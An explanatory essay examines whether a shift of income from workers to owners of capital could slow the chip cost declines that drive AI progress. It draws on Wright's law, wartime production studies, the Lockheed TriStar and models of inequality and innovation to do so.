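# Does concentrating demand among the rich slow the cost declines that drive AI progress?

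## The question and the chain of causes behind it

Many manufactured goods become cheaper as companies make more of them. Computer chips are one example, and they account for a large part of the cost of training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. This has led to a worry that if AI takes over jobs, and the income from those jobs goes to the people who own the machines, fewer people will have money for phones, cars and AI subscriptions. Factories would then make fewer chips, chip costs would fall more slowly, and AI would improve more slowly too.

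The software entrepreneur Martin Ford made an early version of the argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). Ford wrote that a company selling phones or laptops has tens or hundreds of millions of potential buyers, so it can produce at very high volume, which lowers prices and makes quality more consistent. Most of those buyers live on wages. If machines do their work, these people stop buying, companies lose sales and cut more jobs, and the market shrinks again.

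Ford then applied this to technology, which he wrote "could essentially kill itself off". Truly intelligent machines would take trillions of dollars of investment, and no one would invest that much without expecting a healthy market. Automating routine jobs takes less advanced technology, so it would happen earlier, and the market could disappear before intelligent machines were built.

The idea returned to the news in February 2026 with CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 in which office workers lose their jobs to AI and American unemployment reaches 10.2%. Fortune (2026) summed up the fear as layoffs that hollow out the American consumer base. CitriniResearch presented the memo as a scenario, not a forecast, and it is mainly about a recession. The effect on technology costs is a separate matter that depends on a longer chain of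 causes.

### The five links

1. Income shifts from workers to the owners of capital.
2. Spending shifts away from mass-produced goods.
3. Factories make fewer units of the hardware that AI depends on.
4. The cost of that hardware falls more slowly.
5. AI progress slows.

The argument needs every one of these to hold, and each can fail for its own reasons.

The shift of income shows up in the labour share, the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages and other compensation. In a 2026 interview on the economics of advanced AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it at about 60%, with the rest going to the owners of buildings, machines and companies. His guest Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, found it surprising that the share had stayed so high through the automation since the Industrial Revolution. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist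 Robin Hanson argued against Ford that if only labour and capital earn income, capital gains whatever share labour loses. The rest of the chain depends on what the owners of capital do with that income.

When income shifts from workers to owners, the owners will probably consume less of it. The marginal propensity to consume is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on consumption. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* sets it at 0.90 for workers and 0.20 for owners, so each dollar that moves from a worker to an owner reduces consumer spending by 70 cents. These numbers are illustrative, but rich households do tend to spend a smaller part of what they earn.

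One reason is satiation, the point at which a buyer wants no more of a good however cheap it becomes. Imas gives the example of an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each per day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day in total, though the machines could produce 10,000.

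Imas doubts that a real economy would shrink in this way, because the island has no new products and its owners see no reason to invest. He does think weak demand could hold growth towards the low end of current forecasts. But the cost argument would still hold if total spending kept growing, provided the money went to land, personal services or goods that producers make in small numbers.

The step from consumer spending to hardware production is less secure. A drop in phone sales affects AI only if phones and data-centre chips share factories, manufacturing processes or engineering knowledge. Even then, orders from AI companies could replace the lost consumer orders. This happens in CitriniResearch's own scenario, where a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total spending falls from $105 million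 to $90 million while its AI budget quadruples. Chip factories in the scenario run almost at full capacity while consumers cut back. The scenario is not evidence that events would go this way, but it does show that income can move to owners, and households can stop buying, without any fall in the output of AI hardware.

The cost of AI hardware is best measured by price-performance, the number of computing operations a buyer gets per dollar. If price-performance improves with accumulated production, making fewer units slows the improvement. But some of the improvement may be a time trend, which would happen regardless of how many units are made. The larger that part is, the less a loss of customers slows the improvement.

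Finally, cheaper hardware is only one source of AI progress. Companies can also get more compute, the computing power used to train and run models, by spending more. Algorithmic progress lets them reach the same capability with less compute. A slower fall in chip costs would hold AI back only to the extent that progress depends on cheaper hardware.

The effect of an income shift tends to weaken as it passes along a chain like this. If each of the four steps after the shift passed on half of the effect it received, one sixteenth, or about 6%, would reach AI progress. One half is a made-up figure, and some steps could pass on nearly all of the effect, but a large change in who earns income could still produce a small change in the pace of AI.

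### Wright's law

The link between volume and cost has a standard formula. T. P. Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published a study in 1936 of how the cost of an aeroplane changed with the number already built. He found that it fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total. Wright's law is the hypothesis that this pattern holds generally: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which is the number of units ever made. As *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) and many other works present it, the relation is a power law:

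C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C(x) is the unit cost at that level of production, and C₀ is the unit cost at an earlier level, x₀. The learning exponent, b, sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage drop in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. It equals 1 − 2^(−b), so a learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

If a product costs $100 after its makers have produced one million units, then at a 20% learning rate it will cost $80 after two million, $64 after four million and $51 after eight million. Each cut takes twice as much new production as the one before: one million units, then two million, then four million.

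Suppose the makers in the same example expect to sell another million units this year but sell only half a million. Cumulative production reaches 1.5 million instead of two million, and the unit cost falls 12%, to about $88, instead of 20%, to $80. If sales stay at that level, the makers reach $80 after two years instead of one. If nobody bought anything, the cost would stay at $100. Under Wright's law, weak demand delays cost declines but never reverses them.

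The law does not fit everything. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Wright found that the cost of raw materials for his aeroplanes fell by only about 5% per doubling. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* lists computers, solar panels and batteries as technologies that follow the law, and bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as ones that do not. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes the experience curve, which is the relation between unit cost and cumulative production whatever its shape, from Wright's law, which is the hypothesis that the curve follows the formula above.

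For technologies that do follow the law, Our World in Data describes a loop. More production lowers the price, the lower price opens up uses that were too expensive before, and those uses bring in more orders. The worry about AI and incomes is that this loop would weaken because the new customers could no longer afford to buy.

It is harder to tell whether production causes the decline. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on data for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, explain why the two are hard to distinguish. Cumulative production of most products grows at a steady exponential rate, so cost plotted against volume looks the same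 as cost plotted against time. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a great deal for the argument about AI, because a fall in sales slows the cost decline only if production volume drives it.

### Three meanings of market size

People who say that innovation needs a large market may mean many units sold, high revenue or many buyers. These often go together, but not always, and the argument about incomes depends on which one matters.

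| Case | Units sold | Revenue | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million people each buy one $50 chip | 1,000,000 | $50 million | 1,000,000 |
| One firm buys a million $50 chips | 1,000,000 | $50 million | 1 |
| One firm buys 1,000 chips at $50,000 each | 1,000 | $50 million | 1 |

Wright's law ties costs to the cumulative number of units produced, so a million chips lower future costs equally whether a million people or a single firm buys them. If the firm instead spends its $50 million on 1,000 expensive chips, it adds only a thousandth as much production experience. This assumes that every chip counts as one unit, which is doubtful when one chip is far larger and more complex than another.

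Revenue matters because a company that designs a chip or builds a factory has to recover a large fixed cost, so before starting it considers how much money the product can bring in. Ford's point that investors need to expect a market concerns revenue, while his point about high-volume production concerns units. Revenue can rise while units fall if buyers switch from many cheap products to a few expensive ones.

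The number of buyers matters when each buyer wants only a little. Ford asked readers to imagine having one hour to sell as many $50 phones as possible, either to Bill Gates and Warren Buffett or to a thousand average people. The thousand people are the better choice, because nobody buys 40 phones, no matter how rich they are. The example applies less well to chips, because a firm that runs data centres can use a million of them and may want more the year after.

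### Mass consumption or large orders

Two positions follow from this. The first is that mass consumption supplies the scale that innovation needs. Ford (2013), in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*, argued that a firm's purchases are only inputs to something else, and that the chain of sales has to end with a person or a government that wants the final product. A robot in a car factory stops when nobody buys cars. On this view, a data centre's owners will likewise stop ordering chips once too few people can pay for what it produces. Ford's (2009) reply to Hanson, *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, concluded that most of the population would eventually need a supplementary income to keep consumption going.

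The opposing argument is that large orders can lower costs whoever places them. Hanson held that producers can switch to making what the rich want, and that innovation is as feasible for elite products as for mass products. Patel thought it implausible that the owners of very capable AI would stop paying for more data centres and chip factories, even if they wanted no more consumer goods. If they keep ordering, manufacturers keep producing and gaining experience. Hanson and Ford were arguing about the whole economy, and Hanson could be right about that even if a particular technology lost the volume that made it cheap. Chips could also keep getting cheaper because a handful of companies bought enough of them, even if Ford was right that consumer markets would suffer.

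## Whether making more of something is what makes it cheaper

Whether orders come from millions of households or a few large firms matters only if the orders themselves lower costs. Wright's law describes a pattern in past costs but doesn't explain it. Volume could lower costs in several ways, and a fall in sales affects them differently.

### How volume could lower costs

Workers assemble the hundredth unit of a product faster than the tenth, and engineers who watch the line find steps to shorten or drop. Economists call this learning by doing. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of the Lockheed TriStar airliner, writes that in labour-intensive industries such as aircraft, most of the gain comes from workers repeating tasks, while in capital-intensive industries such as semiconductors, it comes from engineers and managers making small changes to the process. In both cases the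 gain depends on cumulative output.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled this trial and error in a way that could explain Wright's formula. In the model, a product with a single part has a cost c between 0 and 1. Engineers try a new version with a random cost in the same range and keep it only if it is cheaper. An attempt succeeds with probability c and then saves c/2 on average, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. As the cost falls, successes become rarer and smaller. In the long run, each doubling of attempts halves the cost.

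Real products improve more slowly because their parts depend on one another. If changing one part means changing two others, a new version helps only when it lowers the combined cost of all three. In the model, a product whose parts change in groups of three becomes about 20% cheaper with each doubling of attempted improvements, which matches the rate Wright found for each doubling of aeroplane production. But the model produces Wright's law only if people attempt improvements in proportion to the number of units they make, and a laboratory can attempt improvements without selling anything.

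Other savings depend on current output. A factory that costs $100 million a year to run, however much it makes, adds $100 to the cost of each unit at a million units a year and $50 at two million. Bigger factories can also use specialised machines that would stand idle in a small one. These savings reverse when sales drop, so at half a million units a year the same factory adds $200 to the cost of each unit.

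Research depends on expected revenue, since a company has to pay for it before the benefits arrive. If a new process costs $50 million to develop and saves $5 per unit, it is worth developing only if the company expects to make more than ten million units. Past sales also matter because they provide cash for research. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) cites evidence that solar manufacturers paid for research out of the revenue from their products. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen argued in 2000 that the link between experience and cost might work entirely through research. In their account, as summarised by Lafond and colleagues in a paper on experience curves, a firm that has produced a lot expects to keep producing a lot, which makes research on the product worthwhile.

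| How the cost falls | What it depends on | What happens if sales halve |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and engineers learn | Cumulative output | Cost keeps falling, but more slowly |
| Factories grow and spread fixed costs | Current output | Cost rises |
| Companies pay for research and new equipment | Expected revenue | Companies cut or delay projects |

None of these requires many buyers. A single customer could account for both the units and the revenue if companies trust that customer to keep ordering.

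### Why the curve does not prove the cause

Cheaper goods sell more, so falling costs can be a cause of rising cumulative production as well as a result of it. If better materials from another industry make a product cheaper every year, more people will buy it, and a chart of its cost against cumulative production will look like an experience curve even if the producers have learned nothing.

The economist William Nordhaus made this objection to the learning models that researchers use in energy and climate policy. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, used a pair of equations that show how large the error can be. In slightly simplified form, they are:

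C = C₀ × x^(−b) × e^(−at)

Q = Q₀ × C^(−ε) × e^(gt)

The top equation makes unit cost C depend on cumulative production x, through the learning exponent b, and on a time trend, a. The bottom one makes annual sales Q depend on cost, which here equals the price. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and g is the rate at which demand would grow if the price stayed the same. If sales grow steadily, cumulative production grows at the same rate as sales. Someone who plots cost against cumulative production will then measure this exponent:

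measured exponent = (a + bg) / (aε + g)

The measured exponent equals the true b when there is no time trend. Otherwise, in a steadily growing market, it is too high. Suppose production has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Cost falls by 5% a year for outside reasons, demand would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. Sales then grow by 10% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. This corresponds to a learning rate of 29%, although the true rate is zero. A government that relied on this figure would wrongly expect its subsidies to cut costs.

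Steady growth also makes volume and time hard to tell apart, even when price has no effect on sales, and two lines of algebra show why. Suppose cumulative production grows at a steady rate r while cost falls at a steady rate m:

x = x₀ × e^(rt) and C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

so t = ln(x/x₀)/r, and therefore C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/r)

The last expression is Wright's law with b = m/r, even though cost was assumed to depend only on time. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Lafond and colleagues tested the relation b = m/r on real data and found that it holds closely for most technologies. For transistors, cost fell at a continuous rate of 0.50 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.58, which gives a ratio of 0.86. The exponent they estimated directly from cost and production was 0.85.

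Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year in these data. If production drove the decline, halving the growth rate of cumulative production would have slowed it to about 22% a year. If time drove the decline, it would have stayed at 39%.

Booms and slumps in sales are of limited help in testing whether making more of something is what makes it cheaper, because cumulative production is a running total that one bad year barely changes. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation which implies that if production grows by 10% a year on average and its growth typically varies by 20 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 4.5 points.

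### How well time alone predicts costs

If time trends forecast costs badly, that would be some evidence that production matters. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested time trends on past cost records. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically reliable improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which left 53, ranging from beer to transistors.

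For each technology, they picked a past year, took the average annual change in cost over the previous five years, and projected it up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The forecasts used no information about production.

Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, much as the statistical theory predicted, particularly once it allowed one year's shock to carry over partly into the next. In the simplest version, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about five times that of a one-year forecast. Part of the increase comes from new shocks that accumulate along the way, and part from uncertainty about the trend, which the forecaster estimates from only five years of changes. So the trends are real, but long forecasts have wide error ranges. The test also covers only technologies that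 did improve, so it cannot show how often a promising technology fails to get cheaper.

Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on experience curves for 51 of these technologies, leaving out one that had no production data and one whose production did not grow. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual future production in its forecasts. Even so, those forecasts were only slightly better than the time trend's. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

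This near-tie follows from the algebra, so it does not favour time as the cause. Lafond and colleagues also describe conflicting results from other researchers. Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves forecast far better than a time trend. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved a good deal while accumulating hardly any production experience. To separate the effects of experience and time, researchers need a case in which production changed abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost.

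### Wartime production as a test

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War because demand was largely exogenous, meaning that causes other than price determined it. Commanders ordered what the fighting required and changed their orders when the fighting changed. The US Army grew from about 190,000 men when war broke out in Europe in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

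Price also mattered less to the officials who placed the contracts. It was one of twelve criteria in 1940, but by March 1942 there were only three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least extra machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Lafond and colleagues do not rule out that price had some influence. Where two planes could do the same job, the cheaper one may have won more orders, and an efficient firm could hope for repeat contracts. But most factories were working close to capacity, so officials had little choice.

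The war also interrupted the steady growth in output that makes most experience-curve data hard to interpret. Orders rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September, dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. The labour hours needed per car kept falling throughout. If current output had been the main reason hours fell, they should have risen again when production dropped.

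The researchers assembled three sets of data. The first gave monthly labour hours per unit for 152 combinations of product and factory, mostly aircraft, but also some ships, and vehicles from Ford's company archives. The second gave the unit costs of 523 military products at an early and a late date in the war, taken from a formerly classified handbook that Diana Greenwald, one of the researchers, found in the US National Archives. The third contained price indices for the contracts of different War Department branches.

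They also had to estimate how much experience the factories had before the war. American firms built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it, so for each aircraft model the researchers added prior experience equal to 20% of its wartime production. They then estimated how much of each month's fall in cost came with growing experience and how much with time alone.

| Data | Average fall per month | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
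|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, by branch | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year and half of this comes from experience, halving the growth of its cumulative production would slow the decline to about 7.5% a year. With almost no new production, the cost would still fall by about 5% a year.

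The learning rates are lower than the often-quoted 20%. Aircraft labour hours fell fast, but hours are only part of the cost, and for the 523 products each doubling of experience cut the full unit cost by only about 4%. Leaving out the time trend would have raised the three learning rates to about 16%, 7% and 12%, so the bias that worried Nordhaus appears here too, though it is modest. Adding a time trend often changed the estimated exponent more than tenfold in Nordhaus's own data, but it changed the exponents for most individual products little in the wartime labour data.

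The even split is an average over very different products, and some of the cost data are weak. When the researchers gave each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out an effect of the original size. When they assumed more prewar experience, the time trend usually accounted for more of the cost decline, but they could not get its share above about 70% without implausible assumptions.

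"Experience" here stands for anything that grows with a product's own output, including practice on the factory floor and research on that product. The study had no monthly figures for that research. The time trend stands for improvements that reached all the products alike.

### Factories under pressure

Comparing factories has its own reverse-causation problem, because governments give orders to the factories that are good at filling them. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that, in American aircraft plants during World War II, production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months. Some of what earlier researchers had taken for learning came from the government choosing plants that were already productive.

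Officials chose plants partly for their efficiency, but the mix of fighters, bombers, transports and trainers followed military strategy. Britain needed fighters early in the war, American bomber orders surged in 1943, and demand for transports rose sharply when ground operations began. Ilzetzki therefore predicted each production line's orders from the output of all the other lines in the country that made the same broad type of aircraft. An increase in these predicted orders is unlikely to have come from the plant's own performance.

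Productivity rose within a year by about a third of 1% for each extra 1% of demand. This held both for planes per hour of work and for a measure that counted factory floor space along with labour and allowed for the hours the plants ran. So the gain did not come simply from larger buildings or longer shifts.

Plants that were already running their equipment for long hours gained about 60% more in output per hour than other plants, and about twice as much in output per unit of labour and capital together. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. A plant near its limit can't fill new orders just by working more, as a plant with spare capacity can, so it has to find a better way of working.

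Several of the mechanisms worked together in these plants. Before the war, companies built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specifications. Assembly-line methods were known but cost too much at peacetime volumes, and orders were too irregular to justify the investment. Wartime orders made the investment worthwhile, so expected sales mattered as well as practice. Plants under pressure also sent more work to subcontractors, and their absenteeism rose less than in other plants.

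The two wartime studies differ on whether current or cumulative output lowers costs. Lafond and colleagues found that monthly output had a negligible effect on cost once they allowed for experience and time. Ilzetzki found that the effect of cumulative output faded quickly once he allowed for current output. He does not take this to refute learning by doing, because the two measures move so closely together in his data that he could not separate them reliably. The difference matters in a slump, because if current output is what lowers costs, a fall in output can raise them again.

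### What a single buyer can do

The US government was the buyer in both studies, although it passed some of the equipment on to its allies. The cost of making bombers and armoured cars fell even though households bought none, which is strong evidence that cost declines don't require mass consumption. One customer was enough when it ordered many units of the same design. Ford alone made more than 280,000 jeeps. The air force agreed to buy standardised planes and had separate centres modify them afterwards, so the assembly lines did not have to stop for special requests.

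But consumer markets did contribute indirectly. Aircraft companies took advice and hired managers from the car industry, which had spent decades learning mass production by selling cars to ordinary families. If nobody had ever sold cheap cars, building planes quickly might have been harder.

The government was also an unusual customer because it would pay what it took to win the war, whereas a private company stops ordering when it no longer expects to profit. One large buyer can push down costs in place of a mass market, but there may be no such buyer when households stop spending, and one that does appear may not stay.

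Chips also differ from the products in these studies. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs, so researchers can compare a plane built in 1944 with one of the same model built in 1943. Many modern experience curves cover a series of new designs, and Lafond and colleagues say this limits how far their results apply to such curves. Labour hours are a natural measure for aircraft, but expensive equipment matters more in chip factories. The half-and-half split is a reasonable starting point for chips, but these differences mean it could be far off in either direction.

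### When experience is lost

The TriStar is a well-known exception to Wright's law, under which unit costs only fall as cumulative output grows. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. Labour per plane followed an ordinary learning curve down to 226,000 hours for the 112th plane, about a sixth of what the first had needed, and then rose.

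Benkard attributes this to forgetting, more by the company than by individual workers. When demand for air travel fell, Lockheed cut production, and when orders recovered, it often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. Its union contract made things worse. Senior workers could claim openings and displace junior ones during layoffs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Benkard considered a 1977 strike as an alternative explanation, but it came when production was already low, and labour per plane did not reach its second peak until 1980.

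He replaced cumulative production with a stock of experience that wears away:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here E(t) is experience in month t, q is monthly output, and δ is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. He estimates δ at about 0.96, so only 61% of the experience at the start of a year is left at the end. This model fits both the fall and the later rise in labour hours.

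With forgetting, a lasting drop in sales can raise costs instead of only slowing their decline. At a steady output, experience levels off at 1/(1 − 0.96), or 25 months' worth of production, and the cost stops falling. If output halves permanently, experience gradually halves too. At the learning rates of 35% to 40% that Benkard estimated, labour per plane would eventually rise by 54% to 67%. Cumulative output then behaves much like current output, which may partly explain why the wartime studies are hard to reconcile.

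Lockheed also lost some of its experience when it introduced a shorter version of the TriStar. Only about 70% of what workers had learned on the older models carried over, even though the same plants made both. New generations of a product may therefore lose part of the earlier gains, no matter how many units the company sold before.

It is unclear how common such losses are. In the wartime data, Lafond and colleagues found that allowing for forgetting somewhat raised the share attributed to the time trend but hardly improved the fit. Benkard suggests that forgetting may be hard to detect in military data because orders arrive smoothly, and a 20% learning rate with no forgetting can then look just like a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. But the TriStar was probably an extreme case, with very low output, much manual work and unusual staffing rules. Factories that rely mainly on machines may keep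 more of what they have learned. A speaker at a US National Academies workshop named American and French nuclear reactors, along with the TriStar, as technologies whose costs rose as companies built more of them.

### Whose output counts

Another complication is that producers may learn from only part of the world's output. Atouife and Jenkins examine this for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Of the two main commercial types, alkaline electrolysers use relatively cheap materials such as nickel, while proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers need platinum, iridium and precise coating methods that the alkaline type does not use.

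Many forecasts put alkaline and PEM electrolyzers on one experience curve. If customers bought only alkaline machines, such a forecast would still show PEM machines getting cheaper, even though no one would be making them. Atouife and Jenkins expect some knowledge to carry over between the two types, but not all of it.

Geography can divide learning further. Chinese manufacturers already make alkaline electrolysers much more cheaply than Western ones do. If governments restrict joint ventures, exports of manufacturing equipment or the movement of skilled staff, the two regions may learn separately. There would then be four learning curves, one for each type of electrolyser in each region. For every group to gain a given amount of experience, the world would have to buy four times as many machines as if all four learned from each other.

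Within one project, experience can also lower some costs globally and others locally. Factories can sell mass-produced parts anywhere, so cost reductions in those parts tend to spread around the world. Planning, permits and construction depend on local workers and rules, so a country may have to build up its own experience. Atouife and Jenkins mention evidence that South Korea lowered its nuclear reactor costs through local experience, even as reactor costs rose worldwide.

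They argue that several arrangements are defensible for electrolysers, without establishing which is correct, and that analysts should compare the results of each. The choice matters for demand as well as for forecasts. A million units of one design, made by firms that share suppliers and staff, should lower costs more than a million units spread over many designs and closed-off factories, even if customers spend the same amount.

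## How the distribution of income changes what gets made cheaper

The number of units that households buy depends on who has the money as well as on how much there is, as Martin Ford's example of the billionaires and the phones illustrates. Economists have built several models of how this affects technology, with different results, largely because in some models costs fall through production and in others progress comes from research that companies pay for.

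### One unit per household

Kiminori Matsuyama's *The Rise of Mass Consumption Societies* (2002) contains the model closest to the worry that concentrating income among the rich could slow AI's cost declines. In the model, all households want the same goods in the same order, such as a fridge, then a car, then a computer. A household wants only one of each good and moves on to the next after buying it. The market for a good is therefore the number of households that can afford it after paying for everything earlier on the list. Industries become more productive as they produce more, so a good's price falls as more households buy it.

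Experience also fades in this model, much as it did at Lockheed:

dQ/dt = δ × (C − Q)

Here C is the number of households buying the good now, Q is the industry's experience, and δ sets how fast experience catches up with sales. If sales stay constant, Q eventually equals C and the price stops falling.

For example, suppose there are 100 households and one good, and the industry's experience is the number of households that bought the good the year before. The good costs $1,000 if none did and $800 if ten did, and each further doubling of that number cuts the price by 20%. Ten households have $1,000 to spend on the good, ten have $800, twenty have $650, forty have $520 and twenty have $420.

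| Year | Price | Households that buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | $800 | 20 |
| 3 | $640 | 40 |
| 4 | $512 | 80 |
| 5 | $410 | 100 |
| 6 | $381 | 100 |

The rich buy first, and their purchases lower the price until the next group can afford the good. The rich also save money as the price falls. A household that paid $1,000 in the first year pays $381 in the sixth, which leaves it $619 for the next good on the list. Industries therefore take off one after another, which Matsuyama calls the Flying Geese pattern.

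Now suppose the twenty households with $650 each lose $130, and the money goes to the ten richest. Sixty households now have $520. The third-year price is still $640, but no new households can afford it, so sales stay at 20 and the price stays at $640. All sixty would buy at $512, but the price falls that far only after 40 households have bought at $640. The transfer moved $2,600 out of $60,200, about 4%.

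Perfect equality stops the process even earlier. If every household has $602, nobody can pay $1,000 in the first year, so the industry gains no experience and the price never falls, even though the good would cost only $381 if everyone bought it. Matsuyama concludes that incomes must be neither too equal nor too unequal. Some households have to be rich enough to buy the expensive early units, and the next richest have to earn enough to buy when the price drops.

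The stall in the unequal case depends on experience fading. Under plain Wright's law, the twenty rich households' purchases would add to cumulative production every year, and by the fourth year the price would fall to about $477, low enough for the sixty to buy. Income growth would also end the stall, but at 2% a year, a household with $520 would need about ten years to reach $640.

The worry about AI is mostly about markets that already exist, and the same example can show what happens when demand in such a market shrinks. Suppose the price has fallen to $381 and everyone buys the good, and then the sixty poorest households are left with $350 each. They stop buying, which leaves 40 buyers, and the price rises to $512 the following year. If experience did not fade, the price would keep falling, but more slowly, because producers would gain experience from 40 units a year instead of 100.

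Fixed costs are another reason, besides learning, that a market needs many buyers. *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*, published by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in 1989, models a factory that makes goods more cheaply than craftsmen do but has a large fixed cost, so it is worth building only if enough households can afford its goods. In Colombia, one of the paper's historical examples, a tobacco boom in the mid-nineteenth century enriched a few plantation owners, who bought imported luxuries. A later coffee boom raised the incomes of many families on small farms, who bought simple manufactured goods that local factories could make.

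### Higher prices or more buyers

In both of these models, buyers matter because they add volume, but rich buyers can also help by paying more. Friedrich Hayek used this point against progressive taxation in 1953, arguing that if taxes make the rich less willing to pay high prices for new goods, companies have less reason to invent them. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that the size of the market is what draws inventors.

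Foellmi and Zweimüller (2006), in *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations*, combine the two effects in one model. As in Matsuyama's model, households buy one unit of each good in a fixed order. But progress comes from research that companies fund in the hope of profit, and each innovator has a monopoly on its product, so it can set the price.

Suppose a product costs $50 to make. Twenty rich households would pay up to $400 for it, and eighty poor households would pay up to $90. Selling only to the rich brings a profit of 20 × $350, or $7,000. Selling to everyone at $90 brings 100 × $40, or $4,000, so the company sells only to the rich. Now suppose the government moves money from rich to poor, so that the rich would pay up to $300 and the poor up to $115. Selling only to the rich now brings $5,000, and selling to everyone brings 100 × $65, or $6,500. The company switches to selling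 to everyone and sells five times as many units, but makes $500 less than before.

In Foellmi and Zweimüller's model, the price effect (rich buyers pay more) outweighs the market-size effect (there are more buyers), partly because of timing. A new product sells to the rich first and to the poor later, so a more equal distribution lowers early profits and raises later ones, and investors give more weight to early profits.

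In the same example, redistribution lowered the innovator's profit but raised output from 20 units to 100, which would reduce costs more where they fall with production. An unequal society could therefore invent more products but get less practice at making each of them.

The price effect also depends on the innovator being free to set its own price. In *Is Inequality Harmful for Innovation and Growth?* (2016), Foellmi and Zweimüller added older producers who can make a version of every good at a higher cost. Their price limits what the innovator can charge. If that limit is $150 in the example above, selling only to the rich brings the innovator at most $2,000, so it sells to everyone for a profit of $4,000. Redistribution then raises its profit to $6,500.

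Growth in this version has a simple formula. Let N be the number of households rich enough to buy every innovative good even at the ceiling price, m the profit on each unit at that price, and F the cost of developing a product. An innovator earns N × m a year. If the interest rate is r and the patent lasts forever, the innovation is worth N × m / r. Companies keep entering until that value equals F, so r = N × m / F. Households' saving decisions make growth equal to the interest rate minus a rate of impatience, ρ, so:

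growth = (N × m / F) − ρ

With 30 such households, a profit of $2 per unit, a development cost of $1,000 and an impatience rate of 4%, growth is 2% a year. With 25 households, it is 1%. Losing one sixth of these buyers halves growth because the same 4% impatience rate is subtracted from the return in both cases.

A transfer from poor to rich raises growth if the recipients still want more innovative goods, because they pay higher mark-ups. It lowers growth if the money goes from someone who cannot afford all the innovative goods to someone who already has them all, because the recipient spends it on things that involve no innovation. Transfers among people who already have all the innovative goods make no difference. A shift of income from wage earners to wealthy owners of capital looks most like the case in which growth falls, as long as the owners are close to satiation and spend the extra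 money on consumption. Much of it would probably go into investment instead, which these models treat very simply.

That case is more common when innovators have a larger cost advantage. If their products cost far less to make than the old ones, the price ceiling is well above their costs, and only the very richest can afford everything new. Almost any transfer towards the rich then raises growth. For AI, this means inequality is least harmful to innovation when new products are much better or cheaper than the alternatives, which is also when AI would be shifting the most income.

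### New luxuries or cheaper versions

Companies can also choose what kind of innovation to pursue. *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2013) distinguishes product innovation, which creates a new good that only the rich can afford at first, from process innovation, which creates a cheaper, lower-quality version that a factory can make efficiently. The paper's model is named after Ford's Model T, which launched in 1908 and sold more than 15 million units by 1927.

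A company that already sells a luxury has a reason to hold back a cheap version, because its rich customers might switch to it. Suppose it sells a car to 20 rich households at $500 each. It could also make a simple car for $50 each and sell it to 80 poorer households at $100 each, for a profit of $4,000. But the rich households value the simple car at $250, so buying it for $100 would leave them $150 better off. To keep them buying the luxury car, the company would have to cut that car's price by $150, which would cost it $3,000 and leave a gain of only $1,000. If the poorer households could pay $20 more, the profit on the simple car would be $5,600, the price cut would cost $2,600, and the company's gain would triple to $3,000.

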